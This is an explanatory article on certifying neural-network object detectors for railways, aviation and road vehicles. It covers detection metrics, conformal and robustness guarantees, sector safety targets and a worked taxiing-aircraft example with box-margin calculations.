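# Certified object detection in safety-critical transport

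## What an object detector outputs and what can be guaranteed about it

An object detector is a program that takes a camera image, or the distance points from a LiDAR (a laser scanner), and returns a list of the objects it finds. Each entry, called a detection, consists of a rectangular box, a class such as "pedestrian" or "railway signal", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Driver-assistance systems in cars use them to find pedestrians and other vehicles. Researchers are also developing them to find trackside signals from a train cab and runways from an approaching aircraft.

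Certified object detection aims to provide guarantees about an object detector's outputs in uses where errors can kill people. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from the French aviation, rail and car industries, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain that this is difficult because data determine a trained network's behaviour, whereas ordinary software follows written instructions. The existing safety standards also date from a time when machine learning was less mature. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), most of them engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways currently use AI only for functions that are not critical to safety.

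### One image of a railway signal

A detector must detect railway signals early, because a ten-car passenger train at 100 km/h takes about 500 metres to stop, according to the paper on *FRSign*, a dataset of French railway signals (Harb, Rébéna and colleagues, 2020). This is why a yellow light warns the driver that the next signal is red. From 500 metres away, a signal fills only a small patch of the image.

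Suppose a cab camera takes a picture of 1,280 by 720 pixels showing a nearby signal, a more distant one half hidden by leaves, and a platform lamp. The picture goes into YOLO26, a recent member of the most widely deployed family of real-time detectors. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that the network's dense mode returns 8,400 candidates for an input of 640 by 640 pixels, whatever the image shows. There is one candidate for each cell of three grids (80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20). Each candidate consists of four numbers for the box and one score for each class.

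Most of the 8,400 scores are close to zero. In this invented example, five boxes cluster around the near signal, the highest-scoring at 0.82. Two boxes lie on the distant signal, the higher-scoring at 0.22, and one lies on the lamp, with a score of 0.35.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of the same detector, describes how NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a preset amount, and repeats with the best remaining box. Ideally, this leaves one box per object. The YOLO26 detector also has a mode that needs no NMS because it is trained to output a single box per object. This mode returns at most 300 detections.

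Finally, the program discards detections that score below a confidence threshold. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), a study of French railway signals, uses a threshold of 0.3. With that value, the final list for the example contains only the near signal and the lamp. The distant signal has been removed, and nothing in the list shows that it is missing.

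Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would bring it back. Other losses happen earlier, and changing the threshold cannot repair them. If two signals hang so close together that their boxes overlap heavily, NMS may delete a real one. Training can also fail. Jocher and colleagues explain that the usual training procedure considers only grid centres inside an object's box. A signal 12 pixels wide in the camera image is 6 pixels wide after the image shrinks to 640 pixels, which is narrower than the 8-pixel spacing of the finest grid. Its box may contain no centre, and then the network learns nothing from that example. YOLO26 avoids this problem by enlarging tiny boxes only while it selects grid centres.

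### Matching, misses and false alarms

Counting a detector's errors requires deciding which detections match which real objects. The usual measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), the area of their overlap divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical boxes).

If a true box is 20 pixels wide and 60 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 5 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 15 × 60 = 900 square pixels. Together they cover 1,200 + 1,200 − 900 = 1,500, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is 10 pixels too far to the right, the IoU falls to 0.33.

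In the standard procedure, which Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, describe, a detection matches an object when their IoU exceeds a set value, typically 0.5. Each object can match only one detection, and the one with the highest score wins. Three kinds of error follow:

- A miss is a real object for which the detector keeps no matching detection.
- A false alarm is a detection that the detector keeps but that matches no real object.
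- A localisation error is the remaining difference between a matched detection and the true box.

A detection with the wrong class usually counts as two errors. If the detector labels a red signal as green, the evaluation records a miss for red and a false alarm for green.

The number of misses and false alarms depends on the IoU chosen as the requirement for a match, so a miss rate means little without the matching rule. The railway study used 0.3. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, used 0.7 because landing requires accurate positions. The box that is 5 pixels off passes at 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

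### Why average precision does not give the miss rate

Researchers mostly compare detectors by average precision (AP), which combines two quantities. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of detections that match a real object. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step gives a series of pairs, and AP adds up the precision values, each weighted by the gain in recall at that step. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives the formula as

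AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the n-th threshold.

A small case shows what gets lost. A test set contains four signals. The detector returns a correct detection with score 0.9, another with 0.8, a false one with 0.6 and a correct one with 0.4; it never finds the fourth signal. AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The errors in operation depend on where the threshold sits:

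| Confidence threshold | Signals missed, of 4 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

Halving every score leaves AP at 0.69, since AP depends only on the order of the detections, but the detector then misses all four signals at a threshold of 0.5. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) argues more generally that AP is insensitive to the scores themselves and does not indicate which threshold to use.

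Oksuz and colleagues present three sets of detections for one photograph that have the same average precision (AP) but quite different faults. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of computer faults in detectors, reports that extra false alarms with low scores barely change AP, even when they are numerous and could affect safety. The common variant called mAP is even further from describing a single operating point, because it averages over classes and often over ten IoU values from 0.50 to 0.95. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, raise the same objection to most research on detection in bad weather. AP is useful for choosing between networks, but a safety argument needs the misses and false alarms at the confidence threshold that the vehicle will use.

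### The kinds of guarantee

Four different statements go by the name of a guarantee, and they differ in what they treat as random.

One kind of guarantee bounds an average error over data like the calibration data, which are labelled data that engineers keep out of training and use to set a threshold or a margin. An example is "On images like the calibration images, the detector misses on average at most 10% of the signals in an image", where 10% is the risk level, written α. Conformal prediction uses the calibration data to enlarge predicted boxes until they contain the true boxes often enough, which gives a coverage guarantee. Conformal risk control (CRC) bounds the average of some other loss, such as the share of objects missed. Neither method requires knowledge of how the network works.

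The bound applies to an average over both the calibration images and the new image, all treated as random. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) stress in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* that the bound is not guaranteed to hold for every image or every calibration set. For example, if a tenth of all images show fog, a detector that finds every signal in clear air and none in fog still meets the 10% bound.

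The main assumption is that the data are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. If the new image were shuffled in among the calibration images, no statistical property would distinguish it from them. Independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d. data) are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. For example, images drawn without replacement from a fixed archive are exchangeable, even though each draw changes which images remain for the next.

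Consecutive video frames are poorly suited to calibration and testing because they show the same signal repeatedly. The railway study took its 3,414 images from 41 videos and left at least five seconds between detections to reduce repetition. Frames from one journey still share a camera, a line and the day's weather. If some are used for calibration and others for testing, the test provides little evidence about performance on a new line. Taylor and colleagues note that weather causes a similar problem in operation, because it persists for minutes and may be rare in the calibration data. The images a vehicle records in a snowstorm are therefore not random draws from the same pool as the calibration images.

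A guarantee also depends on which objects enter the average. Some of the guarantees in the railway study cover only boxes that already match a real signal, so a detector can satisfy them while missing most signals. When the average included every signal in the image, two of the study's three pretrained detectors could not reach the 10% level, because on some images they proposed no box for a margin to enlarge.

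The miss rate also depends on whether it is averaged over objects or over images. If a detector misses the only signal in one image and finds all nine in another, its miss rate is 10% over the ten signals but 50% when averaged over the two images.

The same bound can be given with a stated confidence, as in *"With 95% confidence, the detector misses on average at most 10% of the signals in an image."* If a hundred teams each collected their own calibration data and set their own threshold, the plain average guarantee would allow many of them to have a true miss rate above 10%, as long as lower rates among the others kept the average within the bound. The version with stated confidence limits the teams above 10% to about five in a hundred. This is closer to what an operator wants, since an operator has one calibration set and will use one threshold.

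The 95% refers to the random draw of calibration data, and the 10% to the random choice of a new image. The usual methods of this kind need i.i.d. data, a stronger assumption than exchangeability, as the railway study points out. A team cannot tell whether its calibration draw is among the 5% for which the bound may fail. The bound is also still an average over images, so the fog example applies here too.

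A robustness certificate is a proof about one image, for example that the detector will still find the signal if the image's brightness changes in any way by up to 10%. In the usual definition, given by Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, the certificate guarantees for a network f and an image x that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ of size less than c. Equality is too strict a requirement for a detector, since a box may shift by a pixel without harm, so the certificate must first define which outputs are acceptable.

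Such a proof is deterministic, except that methods that add noise to the image have a small chance of error. Relying on it means assuming that the stated set contains the changes that matter on the line, and that the onboard computer runs the same function as the one in the proof. The proof does not cover images outside that set. The formula also requires only that the output be stable, not that it be correct, so a network that misses the distant signal at every brightness level still satisfies it.

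Transport safety targets are stated as failure rates per hour, such as "The signal-detection function fails dangerously less than once in 100 million hours." That figure is the limit for the strictest level in railway standards. The randomness comes from when parts fail and which situations the vehicle meets. The calculation depends on assumptions about traffic, how faults arise and whether backup systems fail independently of one another.

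A failure rate per hour applies to a whole function, including its sensors, computers and fallbacks, and does not determine how many misses the detector may contribute. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. Missing a signal in one picture may be harmless if the next shows it clearly, but leaves or glare can hide the signal in every picture of it. Multiplying the miss rate per image by the number of images per hour therefore does not give the failure rate per hour.

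### Two meanings of "certified"

In machine learning, a certified output comes with a mathematical proof, most often a robustness certificate. Some authors extend the term to statistical bounds. In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for AI regulation, a certificate is a bound on the probability of failure that applies only to inputs from a stated domain.

In transport, an authority grants certification. The EU's aviation regulation (European Union Aviation Safety Agency, *Article 1*, 2018) defines certification as recognition, based on an appropriate assessment, that a product, part or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. For road vehicles, European Union rules (2024) provide for type-approval, in which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the requirements. In railways, an independent assessor also examines the system and its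 safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A proof is not enough for approval, because it covers only one property of one component, and the authority also considers the hardware, the development process and the consequences of failure. When Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021, the European standard for railway signalling software did not recommend AI above the lowest safety level, whether or not its robustness had been proved.

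Approval does not require a proof of this kind either. Aviation authorities accept software developed under the standard DO-178C, and the related standard for whole systems is meant to ensure a process disciplined enough to limit dangerous development errors. *DEM* (2024), a paper on neural networks in aerospace, treats certification guidelines and formal proofs of robustness as separate lines of work. But *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), which tested an Airbus prototype against three common types of image change, suggests that authorities such as EASA might eventually require confirmed robustness. A proof would then be part of the evidence an applicant submits.

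## From accident-rate targets to requirements on a detector

Authorities approve a whole aircraft, train or type of road vehicle, so a detector has no safety target of its own until engineers derive one. They decide how often a given kind of accident may happen, then divide that rate among the parts whose failure could cause it. The method for choosing the permitted accident rate differs between aviation, rail and road.

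### Targets in the three sectors

In aviation, engineers list the ways each aircraft function can fail and grade each failure by its worst credible effect. The grade determines the highest acceptable average probability of the failure per flight hour. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) calls this limit a quantitative safety objective. EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, contains the limits below. The last column adds the development assurance level normally assigned to each grade. This level determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software.

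| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, or serious injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

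The strictest limit allows one failure in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million hours, so a failure of this kind will probably never happen during the fleet's life.

Railways use similar figures. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a position note from the French rail safety authority, cites the two design targets that European Union law sets for electronic systems. If a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, typically one with several deaths, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If it could directly cause a critical accident, typically one that affects very few people and kills at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. An applicant may use a looser target if it shows that the target preserves the existing level of safety in the country concerned.

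Railway engineers call the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous situation its tolerable hazard rate. The rate for a function determines its safety integrity level (SIL), and the SIL determines which development methods the standards require. SIL 1 covers rates from 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ per hour. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 covers rates from 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ per hour.

*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that published analyses partly disagree on the safety integrity level (SIL) that obstacle detection from a train needs. One analysis arrives at SIL 1 for some automated driving functions and, in exceptional cases, SIL 3 for others. The German research project safe.trAIn instead considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, meaning that the function may fail one in every hundred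 times it is needed.

To convert this into an hourly rate, engineers must know how often such occasions arise. If a train met a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure), a detector with a 1% failure probability would miss one obstacle per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is at the strict end of SIL 1. On a line where obstacles were ten times as common, the same detector would miss 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high a rate for SIL 1.

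Using a human driver as the benchmark also leaves the requirement unclear. According to Thomas and Conrad, simply assuming one human error per thousand hours leads to comparatively demanding objectives. However, they also cite a study which found that train drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they often see the obstacle too late to stop. Based on that finding, a detector as good as a driver would need to prevent far fewer collisions than the first assumption suggests.

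For road vehicles, the standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Its strictest limit on random hardware failures is 10⁻⁸ per hour. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the function is not good enough for the situation, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing.

ISO 21448 prescribes no accident rate. The manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion, which defines the absence of unreasonable risk, and must justify the choice. For example, the criterion may require that the vehicle injure fewer people than comparable vehicles with human drivers. The manufacturer then sets validation targets, such as a number of test hours without a hazardous event, to support the argument that the vehicle meets the criterion.

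Suppose a manufacturer accepts one injury per 100 million driving hours from failures to brake for a pedestrian. It estimates that the driver or the pedestrian prevents a collision in nine of ten such failures, and that half of the remaining collisions cause injury. The braking function may then fail at most 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. This limit depends heavily on the estimate of human behaviour. If drivers and pedestrians prevented only half of the collisions, it would be 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, five times stricter.

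### Why ordinary software has no failure probability

Hardware parts wear out or break at random, and engineers can measure how often. A programming error, by contrast, is present from the start and produces the same wrong output whenever the same input occurs. Pai explains that the aviation standards for software and for the design of electronic hardware therefore deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They instead require a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors, which becomes stricter as the severity of a possible failure increases.

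Engineers follow this division when they draw a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure probabilities of parts into the probability of a system failure. The recommended practice is to include hardware failures in the tree and leave out software errors.

The division works because people can write down what ordinary software should do and check the code against it. EPSF points out that a trained network gets its behaviour from data, so executing its rules correctly does not guarantee the expected result. Nobody can trace an individual parameter back to a written requirement.

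A common check on software testing also fails for neural networks. Engineers normally measure how much of the code their tests run, because code that the tests never run may hide an unintended function. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that nearly any image exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree. A single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network handles other images.

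Some errors will therefore remain in a detector that its developers regard as finished, and a safety assessment needs to know how often they occur. Pai defines this frequency as a failure probability:

P(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in operation, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 otherwise. The network is deterministic, so the randomness comes from which images the camera takes. Pai shows that the probability of a wrong output equals what machine-learning researchers call generalisation error, provided that every wrong output counts as one error.

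Pai then enters this probability in the fault tree alongside the hardware failures and acknowledges that doing so departs from recommended practice. One could define the same probability for ordinary software, but its developers are expected to correct the errors they find, whereas developers of a detector accept a known error rate from the start.

The committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning leans towards the traditional view. Its presentation of the draft, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But it also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and accepted errors. In practice, both views require someone to choose an acceptable error rate.

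Because P(x) describes the operating conditions, the failure probability depends on both the network and its environment. Using the same network at an airport with differently lit signs can raise that probability.

### A worked example: a warning system for taxiing aircraft

Pai adapts his example, an aircraft emergency braking system, from a 2024 safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues. A forward-facing camera films the airport while the aircraft taxis. When a neural network detects a "No Entry" sign, which marks an area that aircraft must not enter, the system warns the crew. The full system can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out.

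Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the system is only a second layer of protection. The assessment therefore classifies a malfunction of the warning as Minor, which allows a rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai assumes two signs on an average flight of four hours and halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The detector is therefore allowed to miss one sign in 5,000.

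The system must detect the sign from up to 85 metres away, at a maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second). At that speed, the aircraft travels about 46 metres if the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The network processes 12 images in that time, or roughly ten per second, and does not have to find the sign in every one.

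The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It fails to confirm the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses in different images are independent, the binomial distribution gives

P(sign not confirmed) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1 the terms are:

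- Exactly seven misses: 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.68 × 10⁻⁵
- Exactly eight misses: 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.32 × 10⁻⁵
- Nine or more misses: about 0.02 × 10⁻⁵

The sum is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ budget. The probability reaches the full budget at a miss rate of about 0.124. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, which is a recall of at least 0.9 on images that contain a sign.

The required number of detections affects this limit strongly, as the same formula shows:

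| Detections needed, of 12 | P(sign not confirmed) at a miss rate of 0.1 | Highest miss rate within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | about 0.17 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | about 0.12 |
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | about 0.08 |

A lower number allows more misses, but also lets false detections trigger a warning more easily. Pai considers only situations in which a sign is present and assumes that nothing else in view resembles one. He acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because they leave out false alarms and wrong classes.

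The choice of formula also affects the calculated failure probability. Dmitriev and colleagues required 5 detections and used a Poisson distribution to derive a permissible miss rate of 0.19. With those values, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice Pai's budget.

Pai also derives a tolerable share of misses within one set of 12 images. The expected number of misses is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.04, so one standard deviation above the mean is 2.24 misses, or a share of 0.187. This can hardly serve as a limit on every approach to a sign, because under Pai's model a detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed it, by missing three or more images, on about 11% of approaches.

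#### The independence assumption

The binomial formula assumes that misses in different images are independent. Pai concedes that this is false, because the images are successive views of the same sign. If misses always occurred together, a detector with a miss rate of 0.1 would fail to report one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget.

Pai replies that the formula only sets the requirements, and that engineers must verify them on realistic sequences. This answer works for the requirement per taxi operation, because testers can count the signs the system failed to confirm. It does not justify the requirement per image, since a detector can meet the 0.1 limit and still exceed the budget for whole signs.

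The independence assumption also hides how demanding a target is. If the failure were Catastrophic instead of Minor, the budget would shrink by a factor of a million, to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the miss rate permitted by the formula would fall only by a factor of about eight, from 0.124 to 0.016 per image. Nearly all of the extra safety would come from multiplying probabilities as if they were independent, which they are not.

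#### The number of test images

Engineers cannot observe the true miss rate and must estimate it from test images. To decide how many they need, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over n independent samples is likely to lie from the true average:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The measured miss rate may be at most 0.1 and the true one at most 0.124, a difference of 0.024. As a safety margin, Pai halves this and sets ε = 0.012. He allows a probability of 10⁻³ that the measurement is further off than that. Solving for n gives

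n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.601 / 0.000288 ≈ 26,393

If the detector misses the sign in at most 10% of 26,393 independent test images, its true miss rate is at most 11.2%, unless the test sample is misleading by chance. Pai chooses 10⁻³ for this risk because it matches the order of magnitude of the safety objective. The match is only numerical, since the safety objective concerns failures in operation rather than the chance of drawing a misleading sample.

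Without the safety margin, about 6,600 images would be enough. Pai also notes that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of errors. With a normal approximation and a miss rate near 0.1, about 6,800 images suffice even with the margin.

All these figures count independent samples from representative conditions. Twelve frames of one sign are not independent, so a test set of this size needs far more separate encounters with signs than a few days of filming at one airport would supply. Passing the test also supports only a claim about the miss rate per image, and does not establish that the system overlooks fewer than one sign in 5,000.

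### What authorities and standards require

Under the rules and standards that apply to learned perception, and those in preparation, neither a statistical bound nor a formal proof is sufficient on its own. Aviation authorities come closest to requiring either as part of the evidence.

#### Aviation

EASA's current guidance is the second issue of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024. Its central idea, learning assurance, extends the traditional control of development errors to training data and model performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, explain that the guidance's objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. Such a bound limits how much worse a network may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. Pai's use of Hoeffding's inequality is a simple example.

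To meet the objective, applicants typically combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis, which can include robustness guarantees. Both statistical and formal results therefore count as evidence in principle, but the methods are still under development. EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project, to identify concrete ways of meeting the learning-assurance objectives, with a "generalisation guarantee" as one of its three main topics. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that regulators are still exploring the formal analysis of neural networks.

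EASA will initially accept only networks that learn from labelled data before they enter service, and only where no part containing machine learning has assurance level A or B. This excludes functions whose failure would normally be Hazardous or Catastrophic, however strong the guarantee. A manufacturer cannot claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. Pai's warning system would qualify because its failure is classed as only Minor.

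The concept paper is guidance, which EASA applies to individual projects through special conditions. EASA is also preparing binding rules, and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period ended in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

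EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 for ten weeks of consultation. The new issue extends the guidance to further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications and has approved a method of compliance for one neural network, a Collins Aerospace system that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it as a trial because its assurance level is low (level D) and the pilot makes the decision. The approval shows that a network can pass through the existing process, but a pilot can catch an error in a recommended altitude much more easily than an object that a detector never reports.

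The FAA's expectations are nonetheless directly relevant to detectors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it wants applicants to define requirements for several properties of the trained model and provide evidence for each. These properties include expected error (a statistical measure), a quantitative level of confidence in the output, and sensitivity to small changes in the input, which is the property that a robustness certificate addresses.

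Both authorities want a shared standard. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation, are developing it as ARP6983/ED-324. The draft covers networks that learn from labelled data and do not change in service, up to assurance level C. An applicant cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment results in a higher level.

SAE's first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026, but warned that the dates could change. EUROCAE lists a companion report with supporting information for June 2027. The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process and includes too little on evaluating the finished network. A guarantee computed on the finished network would be the kind of evidence the FAA finds underrepresented.

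#### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to Thomas and Conrad, it covers the risk from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criterion. A statistical bound can support the claim that a vehicle meets a validation target, and a robustness proof can support a claim about one component. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes a particular guarantee, so whether such evidence is adequate depends on the manufacturer's argument and the people who assess it.

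#### Railways

The European standard for railway software, EN 50716 (2023), mentions AI but gives no guidance on when to use it or how to certify it, according to Thomas and Conrad. EU law offers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. Without that guidance, developers cannot use the first, following an established code of practice. The second, comparison with a similar system already in service, helps little because existing driverless metros run on protected tracks. Developers must therefore rely mostly on the third, an explicit estimate of the risk.

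EPSF's note sets out what such an estimate would need. It requires applicants to determine and demonstrate an accuracy level for each output of the learned subsystem within a stated scope of use. An output counts as accurate only if it is correct and arrives in time. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF, describes a formal demonstration of accuracy as difficult to envisage with current methods. It therefore assumes that the safety demonstration will have a statistical element.

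This leaves room for statistical guarantees, but there is not yet a rule for accepting them. Neither document specifies how many tests would be enough for a given safety target. EPSF presents its note as an initial contribution to the debate and states that it has no expertise in machine learning.

A bound calculated once, before approval, would not satisfy EPSF. The accuracy must hold over time, so the operator has to monitor it. A new signal gantry design or a different windscreen tint could invalidate the original figure. After an accident, investigators must also be able to reproduce and explain what the subsystem did. Reproducing it requires recordings of the subsystem's inputs and probably a network that no longer learns in service.

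EPSF also shows why each output's accuracy matters separately. In its simplified example, a camera-based subsystem reports one of six results. If it reports no obstacle, the train continues. If it reports a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, the train makes an emergency stop. If it reports smoke, the train accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because stopping beside a fire could set the train alight.

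The train brakes for both people and trees, so mistaking a person for a tree is harmless here, but mistaking a person for smoke would make the train accelerate towards them. The safety demonstration therefore needs separate figures for how reliably the subsystem recognises that the track is clear and how reliably it recognises smoke. A guarantee on the average accuracy over all six results does not provide either figure.

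## Box margins with guaranteed coverage

The easiest guarantee to give for a detector concerns the position of its boxes. On a train, a second program may read a signal's colour from the part of the image inside the box, and it cannot do so if the box cuts off the lamp. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding a margin around every box. Conformal prediction calculates how wide the margin must be for the enlarged boxes to contain, say, 90% of the true boxes.

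### Computing the margin

Split conformal prediction leaves the trained detector unchanged. Engineers run the detector on calibration images in which people have drawn the true boxes, and pair each true box with its matching detection. The calculation then has four steps:

1. For each of the n pairs, compute a score, which is the smallest margin that makes the predicted box contain the true one when added to all four sides.
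2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a risk level α and take the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Add this many pixels to each side of every new box.

The score is the largest distance by which the true box sticks out of the predicted one:

s = max(x̂_min − x_min, ŷ_min − y_min, x_max − x̂_max, y_max − ŷ_max)

The hats mark predicted coordinates. If a predicted box has the right size but sits 5 pixels too far to the right, the true box sticks out by 5 pixels on the left, so the score is 5. If the predicted box extends beyond the true one on every side, the score is negative.

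With 999 calibration boxes and α = 0.1, k = ⌈1,000 × 0.9⌉ = 900. Suppose the 900th score is 14 pixels. A distant signal with a predicted box of 20 by 60 pixels gets a box of 48 by 88, which has 3.5 times the area. A nearby signal with a predicted box of 100 by 300 pixels gets a box of 128 by 328, which has 1.4 times the area.

### Why the guarantee holds

The new object also has a score, although nobody can compute it without knowing the true box. If the new box and the 999 calibration boxes are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the joint ranking. The enlarged box contains the object when the new score is no larger than the 900th calibration score, which means that it takes one of the first 900 positions. The probability of this is 900/1,000, or 90%. In general,

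P(enlarged box contains true box) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is exact when no two scores are equal, and ties can only raise it. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), as Andéol and colleagues note in their study of French railway signals, so the method does not add much more margin than necessary. It needs a minimum amount of data. With eight boxes and α = 0.1, k would be 9, but there are only eight scores.

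The proof does not depend on the detector's quality; a poor detector gets wide margins. But the 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets, and with 999 independent boxes, the coverage of a particular margin usually lies between 88% and 92%.

Most studies treat each box as a separate sample, even when several come from the same photograph. Such boxes share the photograph's light and weather, so they are not strictly exchangeable with a box from a new photograph.

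### The shape of the margin

A margin can be additive, as in the example, or proportional to the size of the box. For a proportional margin, engineers divide the horizontal errors by the predicted width and the vertical errors by the predicted height before sorting the errors. If the resulting margin is 0.2, a box 20 pixels wide gains 4 pixels on each side and a box 100 pixels wide gains 20.

In *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2022), an early application of the method, De Grancey, Adam and colleagues worked on pedestrians seen from vehicles. They preferred additive margins, because a nearby pedestrian already has a large box and a proportional margin would make it too large to be useful. For a distant signal, an additive margin is the greater problem because it is large relative to the signal's small box. Andéol and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can determine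 in advance which type is better.

Detectors may also make larger errors on one side of a box than on another. *TriCCOT* (2026), a design for detecting objects in space with onboard computers, therefore calculates a separate correction for each side. According to the paper, these corrections can differ in size and sign, so they can also compensate for boxes that are systematically off in one direction.

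Correcting each side separately requires a stricter risk limit per side, because all four sides must be right at once. The usual solution is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each side a quarter of the permitted risk. With α = 0.1 and 999 boxes, engineers sort the errors of each side separately and take the 975th smallest. Each side then fails at most 2.5% of the time, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 4 × 2.5% = 10%.

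The correction can make the margins wider than necessary, by an amount that depends on how the errors on the four sides are related. If the sides failed independently, the box would fail 9.6% of the time, and the margins would be only slightly too wide. If they always failed together, the box would fail only 2.5% of the time, and the margins would be much too wide. Using a single maximum score, as in the four steps above, avoids this problem, but the worst side then determines the margin for all four.

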